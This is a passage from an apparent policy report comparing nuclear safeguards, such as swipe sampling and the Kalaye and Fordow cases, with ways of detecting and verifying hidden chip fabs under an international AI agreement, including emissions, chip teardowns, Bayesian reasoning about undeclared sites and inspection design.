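These laboratories analyse the material in two ways. Bulk analysis measures the average enrichment of all the uranium on a cloth. If a cloth held 999 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90%, the average would be about 0.8%, barely above the natural level. Particle analysis, which measures particles individually, would detect the enriched particle.

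Finding a uranium particle takes a machine that can search the dust automatically. In one test described in *Secondary Ion Mass Spectral Imaging of Metals and Alloys*, automatic screening found about 2,200 uranium particles in samples of mixed enrichment. The instrument then fires a beam of ions at a chosen particle, knocking atoms off its surface. A magnet separates the charged atoms by mass, and a detector counts them. Nine atoms of uranium-235 for every one of uranium-238 means an enrichment of 90%. A particle one micrometre across weighs a few trillionths of a gram but contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a good count.

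A uranium particle can reveal work done years earlier. Its enrichment barely changes, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and dust can sit in a crack or behind a pipe long after the operators have removed the machines. The IAEA therefore uses swipes to learn about a site's past as well as its current activities.

The enrichment level doesn't show when the uranium was enriched, though. The National Academies list the IAEA's research priorities as including better ways to date samples and to trace the material's origin from its impurities. Nuclear Engineering International describes environmental sampling at centrifuge plants as very accurate but less timely and cost-effective than it could be, so it is better for checking a site's history than for monitoring it daily.

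### Kalaye Electric, 2003

In June 2003, the IAEA reported that Iran admitted having made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, but denied having used nuclear material there or anywhere else in its centrifuge work (IAEA 2003). Iran said it had done all its testing by simulation. It had no duty to declare a workshop that only made parts, and it argued that it didn't have to allow sampling there without an Additional Protocol in force.

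Inspectors saw part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but Iran did not let them take samples. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, repeated the request for sampling to Iran's vice-president on 5 May, according to the agency. IAEA officials asked again during talks in July, according to an agency report quoted by MideastWeb.

Iran finally agreed in August. By then it had altered the premises considerably, and the inspectors warned that this might affect the results. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory.

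Despite the five-month delay and the refurbishment, the samples contained particles of both highly enriched and low-enriched uranium. IAEA officials discussed the results with Iran on 16 September. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride between 1998 and 2002, so its claim about simulation was false.

The HEU particles were harder to interpret. The United States suspected that Iran had made HEU, while Iran maintained that the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. Dawn reported in September that the inspectors could not yet tell which was true. Iran had already given the same explanation for HEU particles at Natanz, according to PBS (2003). Iran's explanation was plausible in both cases because it had bought used centrifuges from the Khan network.

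Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* reports that one room at Kalaye contained particles enriched to 36%, although Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2%. Iran had also moved contaminated equipment between sites, and an official told the newspaper that investigators therefore learned little from finding traces at the new locations. In June 2004, IAEA (2004) still listed the contamination at Kalaye as unresolved.

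The best evidence came from Pakistan, which gave the IAEA centrifuge components to compare with the Iranian samples. In 2005 the agency concluded that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of most of the HEU. The particles that caused the most alarm had therefore probably come from Pakistan's programme. Even after a laboratory has measured a particle's enrichment, investigators still have to work out how it reached the place where it was found.

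A more recent case took even longer. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three undeclared places in Iran. In June 2025 it was still seeking satisfactory explanations. As at Kalaye, inspectors knew where to look before they took swipe samples.

### How far from the building?

Baker's claim that inspectors can detect enrichment particles "from some distance" is true if the distance is short. According to the National Academies, the IAEA takes swipes inside enrichment plants and immediately outside them. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, knew of no public method that could detect or identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away.

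Traces are hard to detect because enrichment plants leak very little. Most of their pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a small hole lets air in rather than gas out. *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) gives measured release rates for a British enrichment site and three plants that convert uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The last column of the table applies those rates to the reference plant, which performs 5,360 SWU and needs about 6 tonnes of natural uranium a year.

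| Site | Measured release of uranium | At the scale of the reference plant |
|---|---|---|
| Capenhurst, whole enrichment site | 0.015 g per 1,000 SWU | 80 mg a year |
| Capenhurst, oldest enrichment plant | 0.021 g per 1,000 SWU | 110 mg a year |
| Capenhurst, newest enrichment plant | 0.0007 g per 1,000 SWU | 4 mg a year |
| Metropolis, conversion, United States | 16.5 g per tonne | 100 g a year |
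| Port Hope, conversion, Canada | 3.7 g per tonne | 22 g a year |
| Pierrelatte, conversion, France | 0.11 g per tonne | 0.7 g a year |

Eighty milligrams is about the weight of three grains of rice. A secret plant might leak more than Capenhurst, and Kemp warns against generalising from one site, but even ten times Capenhurst's leakage would be less than a gram a year.

A standard formula for a plume near the ground gives a rough idea of what a sampler downwind would collect:

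$$C = \frac{Q}{\pi\,u\,\sigma_y\,\sigma_z}$$

C is the concentration in the middle of the plume, Q is the release rate, u is the wind speed, and the two sigmas measure how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. With a wind of 5 m per second and a cloudy sky, the sigmas are about 76 m and 38 m one kilometre away. A release of 80 mg a year would then put about 0.06 trillionths of a gram of uranium in each cubic metre of air.

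Ordinary dust contains much more uranium than the plume. Kemp's 2008 paper gives a typical aerosol load of 100 micrograms per cubic metre for a large city, and a uranium concentration of 1.7 parts per million for average rock. Even if only a tenth of the city's aerosol were soil, that soil would contain about 300 times as much uranium as the plume. At ten kilometres, the plume would be roughly 30 times weaker still.

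In principle, a laboratory could identify an enriched particle in this dust by its isotopes. But less than 0.5% of the uranium the reference plant handles becomes weapons-grade product, so most of what leaked would probably be natural or depleted. Baker's "some distance" is therefore best read as a few kilometres at most, and in practice often only as far as the fence.

### Looking for the conversion plant instead

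Since centrifuges leak so little, Kemp proposed looking for the plant that converts uranium into the uranium hexafluoride they use. A secret conversion plant would strongly suggest a secret enrichment plant. Conversion involves pipes above atmospheric pressure, so the gas can leak out and react with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, a fine dust that doesn't occur naturally. Because the plant handles natural uranium, the detector would have to identify the compound itself rather than rely on isotopes.

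Kemp (2008) modeled a plant that leaked about 10 grams of uranium hexafluoride a day, the rate of an American facility in the 1960s, and simulated how the resulting uranyl fluoride dust would spread from an airport in Texas, using weather records from January 2003. In the simulation, uranyl fluoride made up about one part per billion of the particles in city air 200 to 300 km away. Many laboratory methods could detect other substances at that level, and some could detect them at a tenth of it, but Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride.

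The measurements published in 2010 suggested that detection would be harder. The old American facility had released about 240 g per tonne of uranium, 15 times the rate at Metropolis and 66 times the rate at Port Hope. At Port Hope's rate, a detector would have to pick up about 0.015 parts per billion to work at the same distance. An accident could release vastly more, and inexperienced operators are more likely to have one, but monitors can't rely on one happening.

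For decades, the IAEA has considered a network of samplers. The Additional Protocol allows wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water, soil or plants across a region to look for undeclared activity. The IAEA's board would have to approve the method first, and Germany's Federal Foreign Office reported in 2021 that the IAEA was not using it.

A large 1999 study for the IAEA found that air sampling had the best chance of detection per sample, but that a sampling network could be very expensive. It also found that centrifuge plants would be the hardest of the main nuclear facilities to detect. Plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel would generally be easier to detect because they release krypton-85, a radioactive gas.

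After a positive sample, the monitor would still have to find the source. Analysts would have to run a weather model backwards to estimate where the dust came from, and the National Academies note that the possible area grows quickly with distance. Samples from several stations at known times would narrow that area. The network of stations could still have gaps, because a state might refuse access to some places, or its neighbours might worry about what the samples would reveal about them.

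In 2018 Kemp described a cheaper version to MIT News' *Explained*. Small solar-powered boxes, each with a fan and a tamper-proof seal, would draw air over a sensor that detected the bond between uranium and fluorine. If the boxes narrowed the source to a few buildings or city blocks, inspectors could ask to look inside. Kemp still hoped to develop the sensor, which would need to be extremely sensitive and cheap.

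*Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) reports that no robust system for detecting such traces was in use, and that long-term verification would probably have to rely on other methods because countermeasures are possible. Better weather models and drones have helped since the 1990s, but the amount of uranium that escapes is still tiny.

### What leaves a fab

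A fab's exhaust and wastewater contain many more substances than an enrichment plant's, in much larger amounts. The best known are fluorinated gases. Fabs use carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) to etch patterns, and nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) to clean the chambers where machines deposit thin films. All three are powerful greenhouse gases, so companies and governments already estimate how much escapes.

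Some of the gas breaks down inside the machine. Most modern fabs then send the rest through abatement equipment, which destroys it with heat or plasma. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave default figures for both steps in its 2006 guidelines for national emissions inventories. These are averages that the IPCC has since revised, but they show how much the gases differ.

| Gas | Main use | Leaves the machine unreacted | Abatement then destroys | Reaches the air |
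|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | etching | about 90% | about 90% | 9% of the gas used |
| SF6 | etching | about 20% | about 90% | 2% |
| NF3 | cleaning chambers | about 2% | about 95% | 0.1% |

Real emissions depend on how well the equipment works and how often it breaks down. Some processes create CF4 as a by-product, so a fab can release it without buying any.

TSMC's direct greenhouse gas emissions total about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or roughly 170 kg for each of the 12 million wafers it shipped in 2023. At that rate, the reference fab would emit roughly 330 to 900 tonnes a year, equivalent to 20 to 50 kg of NF3 or 45 to 120 kg of CF4. A secret fab with poor abatement might emit ten or twenty times as much.

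Even the lower figure for NF3 is about 250,000 times the weight of uranium that would escape from the reference plant at Capenhurst's average rate.

The exhaust also contains ammonia, acids such as hydrogen fluoride and hydrogen chloride, and solvents such as isopropyl alcohol. Scrubbers wash out most of the acids, and burners destroy most of the solvents. These substances are much less useful to a monitor because many other industries release them and the acids don't travel far.

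A fab's wastewater contains fluoride, ammonia, copper, polishing particles and tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH), the usual developer for light-sensitive coatings. Fabs commonly treat the fluoride with calcium, which forms a sludge that trucks take away. The wastewater also contains PFAS, long-lasting fluorinated compounds found in some coatings and other process chemicals. Jacob, Barzen-Hanson and Helbling (2021), in *Target and Nontarget Analysis of Per- and Polyfluoralkyl Substances in Wastewater*, found many different PFAS in wastewater from American electronics plants, including compounds that routine tests would miss.

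Water samples may identify a particular site better than air samples, because an inspector can follow a drain or river upstream. The National Academies note that nuclear effluent often binds to particles and settles in sediment, where analysts can measure it later. Persistent compounds from a fab might also collect in sediment, but a plant that sends its waste to a shared treatment works would be much harder to isolate.

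### What atmospheric studies can locate

Scientists have estimated East Asia's fluorinated gas emissions from air measurements. An important station at Gosan, on Jeju Island south of the Korean mainland, measures the gases every few hours and records a rise when polluted air arrives. Researchers use a weather model to trace that air backwards, then calculate which pattern of emissions on the ground best fits the measurements.

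*Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (Arnold et al., 2018) used Gosan's measurements from 2008 to 2015. *Sustained growth of sulfur hexafluoride emissions in China* (An et al., 2024) estimated China's SF6 emissions with a similar method.

| Gas and country | Estimated emissions | Approximate error | Important sources besides chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF3, South Korea, 2015 | 600 tonnes | ± 70 tonnes | displays, solar cells, making the gas |
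| CF4, South Korea, 2015 | 360 tonnes | ± 110 tonnes | displays |
| CF4, China, 2015 | 4,330 tonnes | ± 2,650 tonnes | aluminium smelting |
| SF6, China, 2021 | 5,100 tonnes | ± 300 tonnes | electrical switchgear |

NF3 is the most promising of the three because the electronics industry is its main user. But the error in South Korea's total is more than a thousand times the reference fab's likely emissions. A fab with no working abatement would release a tonne a year, which is still only one-seventieth of the error.

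The maps are also coarse. Arnold and colleagues could identify areas of high emissions in South Korea, which is close to the station, but models of this kind use cells a few tens of kilometres across and often merge them where data are thin. A single cell can contain several chip and display factories. None of these studies tried to single out one small plant, and none could have done so.

Even in a country with almost no electronics industry, where there would be little other NF3 to mask it, a fab's NF3 would be too faint to detect at a distance. If NF3 spread as the dust did in Kemp's Texas model, the reference fab would add about 0.0005 parts per trillion to the air 200 to 300 km away. The background is a few parts per trillion, and its natural variation and measurement error would hide such a small increase.

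Closer to the fab, the extra NF3 would be 5 to 12 parts per trillion at one kilometre and 0.2 to 0.4 at ten kilometres, according to the plume formula. A good laboratory could probably detect this in air collected downwind, provided no other electronics plant was nearby. Inspectors might therefore use air samples to check a suspected building, much as they use swipes, but without having to go inside.

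### What a fab's traces would prove

Finding NF3 downwind of a building, and fluoride and TMAH in its drain, would be good evidence of electronics manufacturing and hard to reconcile with a claim that the building was a warehouse. The factory might still be making displays or older chips, which require many of the same chemicals. If the state had put a secret line inside a declared electronics plant, these traces would provide almost no evidence of it.

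No published chemical marker appears to distinguish a fab that uses EUV from one that doesn't. EUV machines use tin and a lot of hydrogen, and some EUV photoresists also contain tin. But tin is common in solder and display coatings, and many industries use hydrogen. The photoresists might leave more distinctive compounds, but their makers keep the recipes secret, so a monitor has no public library to match a sample against.

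The node is no easier to identify, because the cobalt and ruthenium that some advanced processes use in wiring are also used in other industries. Finding these metals might support other evidence from inside the building, but it would not establish the node.

There may be no chemical evidence of which chips a fab makes. Its emissions depend mainly on its manufacturing steps, so an AI processor and a smartphone chip made with the same process would leave almost the same gases and waste. Uranium is unusual because inspectors care about its enrichment, which is present in every particle of the product.

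A better test for EUV might still be possible. Researchers could compare exhaust, wastewater and surface dust from declared fabs with and without EUV machines, then check whether any difference remains after normal waste treatment. They would need help from chipmakers and photoresist suppliers, and would probably have to promise to keep the recipes confidential. Ideally, they would do this before an agreement depended on the answer.

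## Judge what a discovered site proves

A monitor who finds a suspicious building still has to show that it breaks an agreement. Suppose analysts find two buildings missing from every official list, and informants confirm that one is an enrichment plant and the other a chip fab. In most countries, the enrichment plant would soon come before the IAEA's governing board. At present, the fab would get little attention outside the business press. This difference is partly due to the technology, but more to the rules states have accepted and the number of innocent sites of each kind.

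### An unreported plant and an unreported fab

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to declare all its nuclear material and the material's location. If it enriches uranium at a secret plant, it breaks the agreement whatever the uranium is for, so inspectors don't have to prove that the state wanted a bomb. Particles from the plant may show how highly the uranium was enriched.

The legal position is less clear before any uranium arrives. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in 2009, shortly before Western governments announced it. Baker notes that Iran reportedly did so only after learning that their intelligence services had found the plant. Iran maintained that it had reported the plant early, because the original rule required notice only 180 days before nuclear material entered. The IAEA applied a newer rule that requires notice as soon as a government decides to build. Iran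 had accepted that rule in 2003 and later tried to suspend it. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether Iran had broken a rule, even though nobody disputed that Fordow was an enrichment plant.

Enrichment plants are rare. WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities* (2026) lists 21 in 14 countries, excluding those it marks as closed. The list still includes Natanz and Fordow, despite the strikes of June 2025. It omits Emeishan, which the nuclear analyst Hui Zhang says is one of three large centrifuge plants that China operates, so the true number is probably in the low twenties.

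Even with uranium, finding a plant proves a violation only where the state has accepted a duty to declare it, and that duty doesn't apply equally in all 14 countries. Five are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, India and Pakistan never joined it, and North Korea says it has left. Zhang reports that China, one of the five, began building two more large centrifuge plants in late 2024. An analyst who spots them in satellite images has learned something about China's plans but hasn't shown that China broke a rule.

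Fabs are far more common than enrichment plants. The *World Fab Forecast* (2026) from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, lists 1,612 fabs and production lines, including 150 that may start volume production in 2026 or later. Without those 150, there are about 70 fabs and lines for every enrichment plant. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook* counts 424 fabs and lines that use 300 mm wafers, including research and pilot lines. Nearly all of these are ordinary legal businesses, and building a new one breaks no rule.

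Enrichment also has legal uses, so the contrast is one of degree. A declared plant making reactor fuel is as lawful as a fab making phone chips, and its centrifuges could also make weapons-grade uranium. But an enrichment plant has essentially one product, and the share of uranium-235 in that product shows whether the plant has become dangerous. A logic fab can make hundreds of different designs on the same machines.

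*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is easy to tell apart from anything civilian, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. Enrichment plants fall between the two, and fabs are closer to the fermenter.

### The same sighting with more innocent look-alikes

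Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the number of innocent sites matters. An analyst examines one building among many and finds that it has the features of a hidden site. The chance that it really is the hidden site is approximately:

$$P = \frac{h\,d}{h\,d + N}$$

Here h is the chance that the state has a hidden site, d is the chance that such a site would show these features, and N is the expected number of innocent buildings that would show them too. Suppose h is 50% and d is 90%, so hd is 0.45. Only N changes in the table.

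| What the analyst knows about the building | Innocent buildings that fit (N) | Chance that it is the hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| A guarded hall that might hold centrifuges | 20 | 2% |
| An enrichment plant that the state was bound to declare and didn't | 0.05 | 90% |
| A chip fab, in a country with no register of fabs | 100 | 0.4% |
| A chip fab missing from a complete register | 0.05 | 90% |
| A chip fab missing from a register with two accidental omissions | 2 | 18% |

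An N of 0.05 means a one-in-twenty chance that an innocent site of this kind exists, such as a small laboratory that somebody forgot to report. All the inputs are invented, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages.

A guarded hall proves little by itself, and analysts argued for a long time about what the one at Kangson was. If the hall is known to be an undeclared enrichment plant, hardly any innocent explanations remain. Knowing that a building is a fab is much less informative, because it could still be one of the legal fabs. An accurate register would rule out most of those. But if two legal fabs had been left off by mistake, the chance that an unregistered fab was illegal would fall from 90% to 18%.

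Keeping a register accurate would take continual work. The latest *300mm Fab Outlook* contains 166 updates since the June 2026 edition, including 14 new fabs and lines and one closure. SEMI compiles its fab data from company filings, investor presentations and industry sources, so a monitor would at least have an independent list to compare with states' declarations.

Several weak clues can also add up to a strong case. Suppose investigators find a delivery record that is 50 times as likely for a hidden leading-edge fab as for an ordinary one. In the example with 100 legal fabs, that would raise the chance that the site is a hidden leading-edge fab from 0.4% to 18%. A second clue of the same strength would raise it to 92%, provided it was independent of the first. A delivery record and a rumour from the same informant should count as one clue.

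### What the chips showed about SMIC

The best public evidence about China's most advanced chipmaking came from teardowns of finished chips. The locations of SMIC's fabs were publicly known, but photographs of them could not show which process was running inside. In a teardown, a laboratory removes a chip's packaging, strips the chip layer by layer and photographs it under an electron microscope. Engineers then measure the transistors and the spacing of the wires, and compare these measurements with those of chips made using known processes.

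In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an analysis by Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, concluded from the chip's density that SMIC had made it with a true 7 nm process. They also concluded that the yield was reasonable, citing images from the laboratory TechInsights in which the transistors and lower wiring looked clean and uniform. The conclusion about yield was less secure, as they acknowledged, because it relied partly on remarks from unnamed sources in China.

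Observers also spent months guessing which process SMIC had used for Huawei's next big step, the Kirin 9030, since SMIC had published no plans to check against. A teardown described in TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as N+3, a further development of SMIC's 7 nm process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) measured the closest wires at 32.5 nm apart and found that SMIC had matched the density of TSMC's 6 nm generation by exposing layers several times with DUV machines. Teardowns can therefore provide evidence about a fab's lithography machines as well as its node. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* offers its measurements for that purpose.

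The tools SMIC had bought were much weaker evidence, because most machines for etching, cleaning and depositing films at 7 nm can also serve a 28 nm line. According to Patel, Ahmad and Xie, SMIC told toolmakers it wanted the machines for 28 nm and then used them for 7 nm. If so, an inspector who trusted the purpose stated on an order would have mistaken the fab for a 28 nm one.

Investigators can only tear down a chip they can obtain. Anyone could buy a Huawei phone, but a state could keep all its AI chips in its own data centres. A single chip also doesn't show how many others exist or which building they came from. And an advanced chip in a Chinese server isn't necessarily Chinese-made. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers from TSMC through other companies, and a teardown that year found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's AI processors.

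An agreement could give inspectors easier access to chips by letting them take samples from data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes stripping and scanning chips to check whether a maker has stated their performance honestly or, as a rougher method, comparing them with known devices. Inspectors could also keep reference chips from every declared production line. If they found an AI chip that matched none of these and appeared in no production record, they would have strong evidence that somebody had made or imported it without declaring it.

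### One fab or two?

Analysts can also be unsure where one fab ends and another begins. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two neighbouring SMIC buildings joined by a wafer bridge, an overhead track that carries wafers between them automatically. According to the paper, the buildings form one continuous cleanroom for production purposes, but American export rules treated them as separate. The US government had put one on the Entity List, its export blacklist, while the other could import a wide range of tools because it officially ran only older processes.

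They found similar pairs elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, which was not on the list, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. They conclude that governments should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, because nobody can control how a tool is used once it has entered the country.

The layout supports suspicion more than proof, because an image can show the bridge but not what crosses it. SemiAnalysis was also arguing for tougher controls. Still, regulators evidently thought the problem was real. A US rule issued about five weeks later (Federal Register, 2024) counts each building as a separate facility, but if buildings are connected so that production can run across them, an exporter must treat all of them as making advanced chips unless it can show that the destination building doesn't.

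That rule shifts the burden of proof to the exporter, who can more easily ask the customer for evidence. It doesn't cover neighbours without a physical connection, such as Pengjin and PXW. Nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq that neighbouring buildings matter, and some safeguards agreements now require states to declare certain non-nuclear buildings beside nuclear ones.

### Three ways to make chips off the books

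Many fabs will be known and legal, so a monitor also needs to consider what a state could hide inside them. Baker describes three routes to secret chips and a set of checks for each. The table's last column adds the commercial information that each set would put at risk.

| Route | Proposed checks | Trade secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting what declared machines make | Meters on machines or their power supply, purchase records, monitored exits | Output, yield and customers |
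| Adding undeclared machines to a declared fab | Machine counts, comparison of rooms with building plans, purchase records, monitored entrances and exits | Choice of tools, layout and bottlenecks |
| Building an undeclared fab | Satellites and spies, suppliers' sales records, challenge inspections | Suppliers' customer lists, and the secrets of any innocent site inspected by mistake |

For a state that already has a leading-edge fab, under-reporting would be the easiest option. It needs no new building, machines or supplier, and the discrepancy would be small relative to the fab's output. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, all carrying H100-sized dies, would process about 15 million candidate dies a year. If the true yield were 80% and the operator reported 79.3%, the difference would be about 100,000 chips a year, as many as the reference fab makes. A monitor would therefore have to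 count working chips and watch the rejects being destroyed rather than rely on reported yields.

Purchase records would be a useful cross-check, because every wafer start uses a blank wafer and a handful of companies make most of the world's supply. Monitoring exits would help less than it did in nuclear arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for objects several metres long. Wafers, by contrast, travel in 25-wafer carriers that one person can lift. The reference fab's wafers for a year would fill only 80 to 212 carriers, so inspectors would need to check small parcels as well as lorries.

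*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a stricter approach, originally for a plant making security processors that rival states both have to trust. Some of the machines would be locked so that they could make only an approved design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise any change. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the finished chips. Toolmakers would have to develop the locks, but inspectors might be able to use a simpler version sooner. Because a chip's design enters the fab on its masks, they could keep a record of every mask and check which ones the fab was using.

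Adding undeclared machines unnoticed is harder. Inspectors who can walk through the building should find an extra EUV machine. They would compare the building with its plans to make sure they had seen every room, as nuclear inspectors do. Smaller tools would be easier to overlook, especially among hundreds of similar ones, but a few extra etching machines can't make a chip by themselves.

An undeclared fab is the most demanding of the three routes because the state has to obtain and hide everything at once. But for a state with no declared fab, it may be the only route apart from smuggling. It could also become more attractive if inspections made the other two too risky.

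The nuclear record suggests this shift is likely. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria all had undeclared facilities. Inspections of declared plants appear to have worked well enough that states turned to undeclared ones. If fab inspections worked equally well, searching for hidden fabs would matter more after an agreement started than it does now.

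### What inspections would cost

The number of visits looks manageable. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs, according to Baker. Inspecting 80 sites every month would take 960 visits a year, about a third of the 2,900 inspections the IAEA carried out annually in 2019 and 2020. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, with cameras, staff interviews and stock audits, as feasible in less than a year.

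These estimates depend on Baker's assumption that inspectors can measure output without interrupting production. Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. For example, depreciation on a $20 billion fab written off over five years is about $11 million a day, whether or not the fab is running.

Protecting trade secrets is the more difficult problem with inspections. Wasil and colleagues say fab inspections could compare declared with actual capacity, but describe them as invasive, resource-intensive and a threat to intellectual property. A chipmaker's yield, choice of machines and settings for each step distinguish it from competitors, and some of the inspectors might come from those competitors' countries. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. States can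 use satellites and intelligence to look for an undeclared fab without the owner's consent, but checking production inside a declared fab requires cooperation.

Nuclear inspectors usually manage without learning the valuable details of centrifuge design. It is uncertain whether fab inspectors could do the same. Daley argues that a monitoring system should separate the fact it has to establish from everything else, and let the inspected party see what data leave the site. At a fab, that might mean a sealed counter that shows only whether the month's total matches the declaration. Chipmakers would probably accept this more readily than a live record of each machine, but it would give inspectors less information for investigating a mismatch.

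*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or production. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. It also suggests using neutral third parties as verifiers and sharing data in ways that protect privacy. These checks are designed to detect tampering rather than hidden production, so a fab could pass them all and still under-report its output. The proposal for neutral verifiers is the most applicable to hidden production, because a chipmaker might give them figures it would never show a rival government.

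Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty would monitor the AI chip supply chain from memory production to server assembly, along with important inputs such as EUV machines. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but the treaty would treat sales of chipmaking equipment more cautiously because a state could join, build up its industry and then withdraw. Tracking chips through several stages would make under-reporting harder, because anyone hiding chips would also have to falsify the memory and packaging records. If monitoring proved impossible, MIRI suggests banning all new AI chips. This would simplify inspection, but inspectors would still need to check that the remaining fabs weren't making AI chips.

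### When a discovered fab would count as proof

If an agreement banned only secret AI chip production, inspectors would have to prove what a fab had made, and the owner could say that it made phone chips. They would not need to prove this if the agreement instead required every fab with certain equipment to be declared, whatever its product. Finding an undeclared EUV machine in a cleanroom would then prove a violation, even if inspectors never found an AI chip. Proving that the fab had made AI chips would still take chips, masks or production records.

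The duty to declare a site would have to begin when a government or company decides to build, to avoid repeating the dispute over when Iran had to declare Fordow. States would also need an initial period in which to correct their declarations without penalty. Otherwise the first few discoveries might be forgotten pilot lines and university laboratories, and governments would come to treat missing entries as clerical errors. The definition of a site should include connected buildings, neighbouring buildings under the same control, and warehouses that store tools, even if they operate under different company names.

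Node names would be a poor basis for the rules. SemiAnalysis reported that the Chinese memory maker CXMT escaped an American limit of 18 nm in 2023 without changing its process, because regulators changed how they calculated the figure. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm so that nothing would look improper. A rule published in the Federal Register in December 2024 replaced that limit with physical measurements. Memory now counts as advanced if each cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A laboratory can measure both on a finished chip. An agreement could similarly define advanced logic by transistor density or wire spacing.

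Inspectors would need a right of access that they could use in practice. Ordinary safeguards agreements allow special inspections of suspected sites, but Baker finds that the IAEA rarely requests them, because governments expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first. Investigations of undeclared sites in Iran, North Korea and Syria began mainly with tips from intelligence agencies, which may be unwilling to publish what they know. A fab agreement could set a low threshold for a visit, such as a satellite image plus one unexplained purchase, require access within a few days, and make refusal a violation in itself.

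Asking for an explanation is also worthwhile, because a false answer can be informative. Syria told the IAEA that some suspect material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid.

Finally, governments would have to agree in advance which violations were serious and how to respond to them. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept, not a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators on fabs would face a similar choice. A half-finished cleanroom with no machines in it would violate only the duty to declare, so governments would have to decide whether to act on that or wait for the machines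 to arrive.

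## Work out how much warning a find would give

Governments can use proof of a violation only if it arrives before the output they want to prevent. Warning time measures the gap:

$$\text{warning time} = \text{date of first output that matters} - \text{date of detection}$$

Warning time runs from the discovery of a site until the reference plant has made one significant quantity of HEU or the reference fab has made 100,000 H100-equivalents. It is negative if the site reaches that output before anyone finds it. Kangson's warning time was probably negative by years, because North Korea built the site in the early 2000s and researchers identified it in 2018. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and told them that construction had begun in April 2009 and that the plant was already enriching uranium.

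"Detection" could mean the first suspicion or the point when a government is confident enough to make an accusation, and at Fordow these were years apart.

### Fordow's calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | Satellite images show construction at the site |
| 2006 | Construction resumes; according to several governments, design work on the enrichment plant begins |
| Second half of 2007 | Iran's own date for the start of the plant |
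| Early 2009 | American agencies become confident that it is an enrichment plant |
| 21 September 2009 | Iran tells the IAEA that it is building a new plant |
| 25 September 2009 | The United States, Britain and France announce the site publicly |
| 26–27 October 2009 | Inspectors visit and find pipes and cables but no centrifuges |
| December 2011 | Enrichment begins, under inspection |
| January 2016 | The nuclear deal takes effect and bars enrichment there |
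| November 2019 | Enrichment resumes |
| November 2022 | Iran begins enriching to 60% at the plant |
| 22 June 2025 | American aircraft bomb it |
| November 2026 | Inspectors still have no access |

Most of the dates up to 2009 come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009). The start date is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) thought the early tunnels might have been unrelated to enrichment, but it later wrote (2025) that Iran had been building Fordow under the Amad Plan, its earlier weapons programme, to make weapons-grade uranium. If so, Iran had worked on the site for at least five years before the public heard of it.

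American officials would not say when they first learned of Fordow, but in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), they said they had known about it for several years and had information about its purpose from the beginning. They waited because a site at an early stage of construction could have had several uses. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* dates their high confidence to early 2009, around the time Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges.

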